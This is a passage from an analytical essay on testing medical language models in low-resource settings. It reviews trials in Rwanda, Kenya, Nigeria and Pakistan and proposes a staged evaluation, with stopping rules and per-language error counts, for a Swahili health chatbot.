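Premise 3 makes the patient's language a requirement, so one capable model that reliably preserved patients' meaning while reasoning in English would refute it. Better results from reasoning in Swahili would be weaker evidence for the premise, because they might show only that the particular model translates badly. To check, the researchers could add a short English note explaining the local expression and run the English version again. If the difference disappeared, the model had needed the explanation but could reason about the expression in English. If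 the difference remained, it would be the first good medical evidence for premise 3.

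## Testing a system with the clinicians and patients who will use it

A language gap is the difference between the same model's performance in two languages. Suppose a chatbot recognises 95 of every 100 danger signs in English and 85 in Swahili. A mother in Tanzania can't use that ten-point gap to decide whether to rely on the chatbot, because her choice is between the chatbot in Swahili and whatever help she can get without it.

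### Comparing a tool with the care people get now

For a tool that is meant to get sick children to a clinic, the comparison that matters to her is

benefit = danger signs acted on with the tool − danger signs acted on without it

Suppose 100 children in one district have a danger sign, and 70 of their families would go to a clinic at once without the chatbot. If all the families follow the chatbot's advice, 85 will go, so 15 more children get care in time despite the ten-point gap. In a district where 90 families would have gone anyway, five fewer children would get care in time with the same chatbot. "Better than nothing" is therefore the wrong standard wherever people already seek care, as most families did in the Tanzanian study of fatal malaria.

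If the health ministry pays for the chatbot, Swahili speakers may be better off than before and still have a fair complaint. They help to fund a service that misses three times as many danger signs in their language as in English, and the ministry could have spent more on the Swahili version. People who get the worse version also often had the worst care already.

The complaint is sound, but it is mainly a reason to improve the Swahili version. Withdrawing a tool that helps Swahili speakers would leave them worse off and benefit nobody. It would be different if the ministry used the chatbot as an excuse to close a clinic, because the chatbot would then replace better care.

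### Health workers' questions in Rwanda

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compared models with local clinicians in a low-resource language. In the study, 101 Rwandan community health workers, who have narrow training and provide much of the country's frontline care, recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Nurses accepted 5,609 of the 7,143 recordings. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five models then wrote answers.

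Six senior Rwandan doctors rated a sample of the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 measures, including medical accuracy, likelihood of harm and understanding of the local context. They rated answers to 416 questions in English and another 108 in Kinyarwanda. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the raters could not agree.

In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53. Gemini outscored the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points per measure. In Kinyarwanda, the scores of four models fell by an average of 0.15 points and stayed above the clinicians' scores. The fifth, the medical model Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable in Kinyarwanda. (*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* gives the Rwandan drop as 0.2 to 0.3 points, but the published Rwandan paper gives 0.15.)

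The 0.15 is a rough estimate of the language gap because the raters saw different questions in each language. It also leaves out speech recognition errors, because linguists corrected all of the software's transcripts of the recordings before the models received them.

The models' lead over the clinicians may partly reflect the length of their answers. Rutunda and colleagues note that the raters seemed to favour structured, comprehensive answers, and the general practitioners scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content but only 3.38 for including everything important. In one published example, a health worker asks how to help a distressed woman of 52, who weighs 38 kilograms and has been speaking loudly at a commemoration of the 1994 genocide. In two sentences, the clinician suggests post-traumatic stress disorder and recommends a psychiatrist. Gemini's answer runs to several hundred words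 and covers breathing exercises, food, referral, confidentiality and the health worker's own wellbeing. A health worker who is with the patient might prefer the shorter answer.

On the other hand, the study may understate how much a model would help. The clinicians answered as if Rwanda had an advice line for community health workers. Without one, workers usually decide alone, and the study didn't measure how well they do that.

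### Better notes in Kenya, but no clear change in outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of GPT-4o during real patient visits in Kenya. It took place at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company, and staffed by clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the clinics' record system with GPT-4o and 51 to use it without. GPT-4o read the officers' notes as they worked and marked them green, yellow or red, with advice. Patients never saw its output.

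The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of family doctors judged each case without knowing whether the officer had used the model.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the GPT-4o group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were lower with GPT-4o (odds ratio 0.77, confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, probably because the two groups' patients came from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the GPT-4o group and 401 in the other. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but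 a small one is possible.

The officers' notes did improve. The odds that reviewers judged the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the officer had GPT-4o, and the results were similar for treatment plans. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), doctors also rated the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. These gains may be real but too small to detect in a trial where only one patient in 50 had a treatment failure. The tool may also have improved the officers' notes more than the care they gave.

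Officers often did not fully follow the tool's most serious warnings. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the reviewers considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated an earlier version of the tool. Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers had asked GPT-4o for advice. They judged 99% of the replies consistent with local guidelines, although nobody had given the model those guidelines. They also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 replies (7.8%), most often about medication. Follow-up found no patients harmed as a result.

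Of the harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) appeared in the officers' final notes. The officers' first notes contained a safety concern in 547 cases, and the tool helped to reduce the risk in only 118 (22%) of them. The researchers conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a later audit found omissions in most of the cases that reviewers had classed as major concerns, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who kept that treatment in the final notes was not necessarily following the tool.

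Some of the model's mistakes were interpretations that might have been reasonable elsewhere but didn't fit the local setting. It flagged a blood-oxygen reading of 95% as abnormal, although the reviewers considered it normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. It also expanded "FGC", which the officer had used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

### Doctors who examined the same patients in Nigeria

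Reviewers who only read the notes can't know what the health worker failed to ask. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. A health worker with a three-year diploma interviewed each of 660 patients, wrote a plan, and revised it after receiving a model's comments. A doctor then examined the same patient from scratch and provided the treatment, so the model's advice could not harm anyone. The doctor then rated both of the health worker's plans without being told which one had been revised.

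After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them give better care. In the 450 cases suitable for comparison, the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans. With the model's help, the share of plans with an error fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which is compatible with no effect.

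Academic doctors also read the notes for 59 patients, whom the researchers had chosen mainly because the first doctor's ratings suggested serious harm or a large change between the two plans. They were much more favourable:

| Who judged the plans for these 59 patients | Original plans with an error | Change with the model's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Academic doctors who read the notes | 63% | 16 points lower |
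| Doctors who had examined the patients | 93% | 4 points lower (not significant) |

The academics may have been right. They gave the model more credit for prompting treatment of high blood pressure, which can prevent a stroke years later. The doctors in the clinic may have thought that high blood pressure wasn't the patient's main problem or that the extra treatment wouldn't work.

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on either group's opinion. The model led health workers to order fewer malaria tests, which was sensible in the dry season, when only 2.6% of patients tested positive. But it also led them to order 27 more tests for anaemia and 15 more for urinary infections, and only one of each was positive. The on-site doctors were also an imperfect standard, since they ordered no test for about nine in ten of the patients who turned out to be anaemic.

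The quality of the health workers' notes explains only part of the disappointing result. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the model the doctor's record of the symptoms instead, its suggestions about tests moved somewhat closer to the doctor's decisions, but its suggestions about drugs hardly changed. A stronger model might do better, since more than a third of this one's suggestions, which averaged about four per patient, would have moved the plan further from the doctor's.

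### Right and wrong advice for doctors in Pakistan

The most impressive gain comes from a trial that used written cases instead of patients. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* gave 58 Pakistani doctors 75 minutes to work through up to six cases. Those who could consult a model scored 71.4% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

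Doctors still outperformed the model, GPT-4o, in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university whose researchers led the trial. The lead researcher, Ihsan Qazi, said these cases involved warning signs and context that the model seemed to have missed. A clinic might not want to give up that help for a higher average.

Doctors can also accept a model's mistakes. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 Pakistani doctors advice from GPT-4o on six cases. For half of the doctors, they deliberately inserted mistakes into the advice on three of those cases. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The doctors who received the flawed advice scored 14 points lower overall than the others. Since the advice was flawed on only half of their cases,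 the gap on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

Testing the model alone would be misleading because it would not show whether clinicians ignore good warnings, as they did in Nairobi, or accept bad advice, as they did in Pakistan. A hospital therefore needs to test the tool with its own staff.

### Which languages these studies tested

These studies reveal little about a patient who uses a chatbot in her own language. The "probably" entries below are inferences from the setting and the English text that the studies quote:

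| Study | Language of patients | Language of clinicians' notes or questions | Language of the model's advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rwanda | No patients took part | Kinyarwanda, with English translations | English and Kinyarwanda |
| Kenya, trial and safety study | Probably Swahili or English | Probably English | Probably English |
| Nigeria | Probably Hausa for most | Probably English | English |
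| Pakistan, both trials | No patients took part | Probably English | Probably English |

In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, a trained person listened to the patient and wrote a clinical note. If a mother in Nairobi said *degedege*, the officer could write "convulsion", so GPT-4o didn't have to process the Swahili. The Ugandan epilepsy study relied on clinicians in the same way. Having clinicians translate is a sensible way to use an English-centric model, and it may preserve many of the benefits of language-concordant care. But a chatbot for patients has no clinician to translate, so the Kenyan safety results don't apply to it.

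The Rwandan study tested a low-resource language, but trained workers asked the questions. They had learned to give the patient's age, symptoms and history in a standard order, and the nurses rejected recordings that lacked essential details. A frightened parent may send only a few words that leave out much of this information.

The Kenyan trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, probably including a child who had just had a convulsion. Its finding that the tool was safe therefore applies to the officers' less urgent patients.

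### A test sequence for a new deployment

Suppose the Tanzanian health ministry wants to offer a Swahili chatbot by phone. It could test the system in five stages, each riskier or more expensive than the one before:

1. Run it silently on real messages, while staff answer patients as usual.
2. Have Tanzanian clinicians score the answers in Swahili.
3. Test it on unedited recordings, if patients will speak to it.
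4. Let a small number of patients use it, with rules for stopping if it misses danger signs.
5. Compare patients' outcomes with those under existing care.

In silent running, the system writes answers to patients' unedited messages but nobody sends the answers, which avoids putting anyone at risk. Silent running can't show how patients would reply to the system's follow-up questions, so actors or volunteers should also hold whole conversations with the system.

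The clinicians who score the answers should read the original Swahili messages, because an English translation could hide a misunderstanding from them as well as from the model. They should also score the staff's answers, without knowing which answers came from the model. The Rwandan experience suggests setting the same length limit for both, so that answers don't score higher just for being longer. In a sample of cases, a clinician should also examine the patient, as in Kano, to find out what was missing from the message.

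### Patients who speak instead of typing

Voice messages make a chatbot accessible to people who can't read, but they add another place for meaning to get lost. Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

Suppose the mother says "*mtoto hana homa lakini alipata degedege leo asubuhi*" ("the child has no fever but had a convulsion this morning"). The sentence has eight words, so any single mistake gives an error rate of 12.5%. If the software drops *leo* (today), the sentence is slightly vaguer. If it writes *ana* in place of *hana*, the sentence means that the child has a fever. If it writes *ndege* (bird) in place of *degedege*, the convulsion is missing from the transcript.

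The ministry should therefore count transcription mistakes in symptoms, numbers, drug names and negations separately. It can also give the model both the raw and the corrected transcript and compare the answers to see how much harm the speech recognition does. Rutunda and colleagues had both versions but gave the models only the corrected text.

The recordings must come from the places where people will use the service. The Rwandan health workers were told to find a quiet room and check their microphones, but the nurses still rejected 21% of the recordings for problems such as poor sound and missing information. A mother calling from a bus station with a crying child will be harder to understand. The chatbot should give any urgent advice first, then repeat the main facts aloud and ask her to confirm them.

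One result from Rwanda is encouraging for systems that translate speech into English before reasoning. Linguists left 2,711 of roughly 2,800 GPT-4o translations from Kinyarwanda unchanged, compared with 586 of 2,784 from a local translation program. However, the linguists started from the machine's version, which makes small mistakes easy to let pass, and from transcripts that someone had already corrected.

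### When to stop a pilot

The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that could recommend halting it and that reviewed it early, after the first 1,000 patients. That was reasonable for a tool that advised clinicians. A chatbot that advises patients directly needs a stopping rule fixed in advance, because no clinician is there to catch the mistake if it misses a child's convulsion.

For example, the ministry might decide that missing 2% of danger signs is tolerable but missing 10% is not, and stop the pilot if the chatbot misses five or more of the first 100 signs. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 2% would then have about a 5% chance of being stopped unnecessarily, while one with a true miss rate of 10% would have a 98% chance of being stopped. The ministry should also pause the pilot at once if a patient dies or suffers serious harm after a missed sign.

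The chatbot's output won't show which danger signs it missed, so during the pilot a Swahili-speaking nurse should read every message, including those classified as harmless, and call back anyone who was wrongly reassured. If one message in 50 contains a danger sign, the nurse will have to read about 5,000 to find 100. The nurse should also count false alarms, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would miss no danger signs but would overwhelm the hospital.

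Missed danger signs need to be counted separately for each language. If 90% of users write in Swahili and 10% in Sukuma, a chatbot that misses 1% of danger signs in Swahili and 11% in Sukuma has an overall miss rate of 2%, which the ministry had decided to tolerate.

### Measuring outcomes, and testing again after an update

Only the last stage can show whether patients are better off. The ministry could offer the chatbot in some randomly chosen districts before others and compare how many sick children reach a clinic in time, how many go to hospital and how many die. It should count everyone in those districts, including people who never use the chatbot, because the service may help only those who are confident using a phone.

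Such a trial has to be large. The Kenyan researchers planned for 9,000 patients, enough to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Their best estimate of the actual effect was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and detecting a fall that small would take around 40,000 patients on similar assumptions. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital stays. A ministry that can't afford this could measure how quickly children with danger signs get treatment, because these cases are more common than deaths and the speed of treatment is closely connected to death.

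Checking must continue after the launch, but having doctors read everything would be too expensive. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that reviewing one question per working day from each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate the study paid its raters. The ministry could instead have clinicians review every suspected emergency and a random sample of other conversations in each language.

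The ministry should also repeat the early stages whenever the supplier changes the model. Every study described here that names its model used GPT-4o or others of roughly the same age, and much stronger models have since been released. A replacement will probably do better on average, but it could improve in English and still get worse in Sukuma. Saved messages and recordings from the pilot, along with the clinicians' verdicts on them, would let the ministry check for this in days, before any patient uses the new version.
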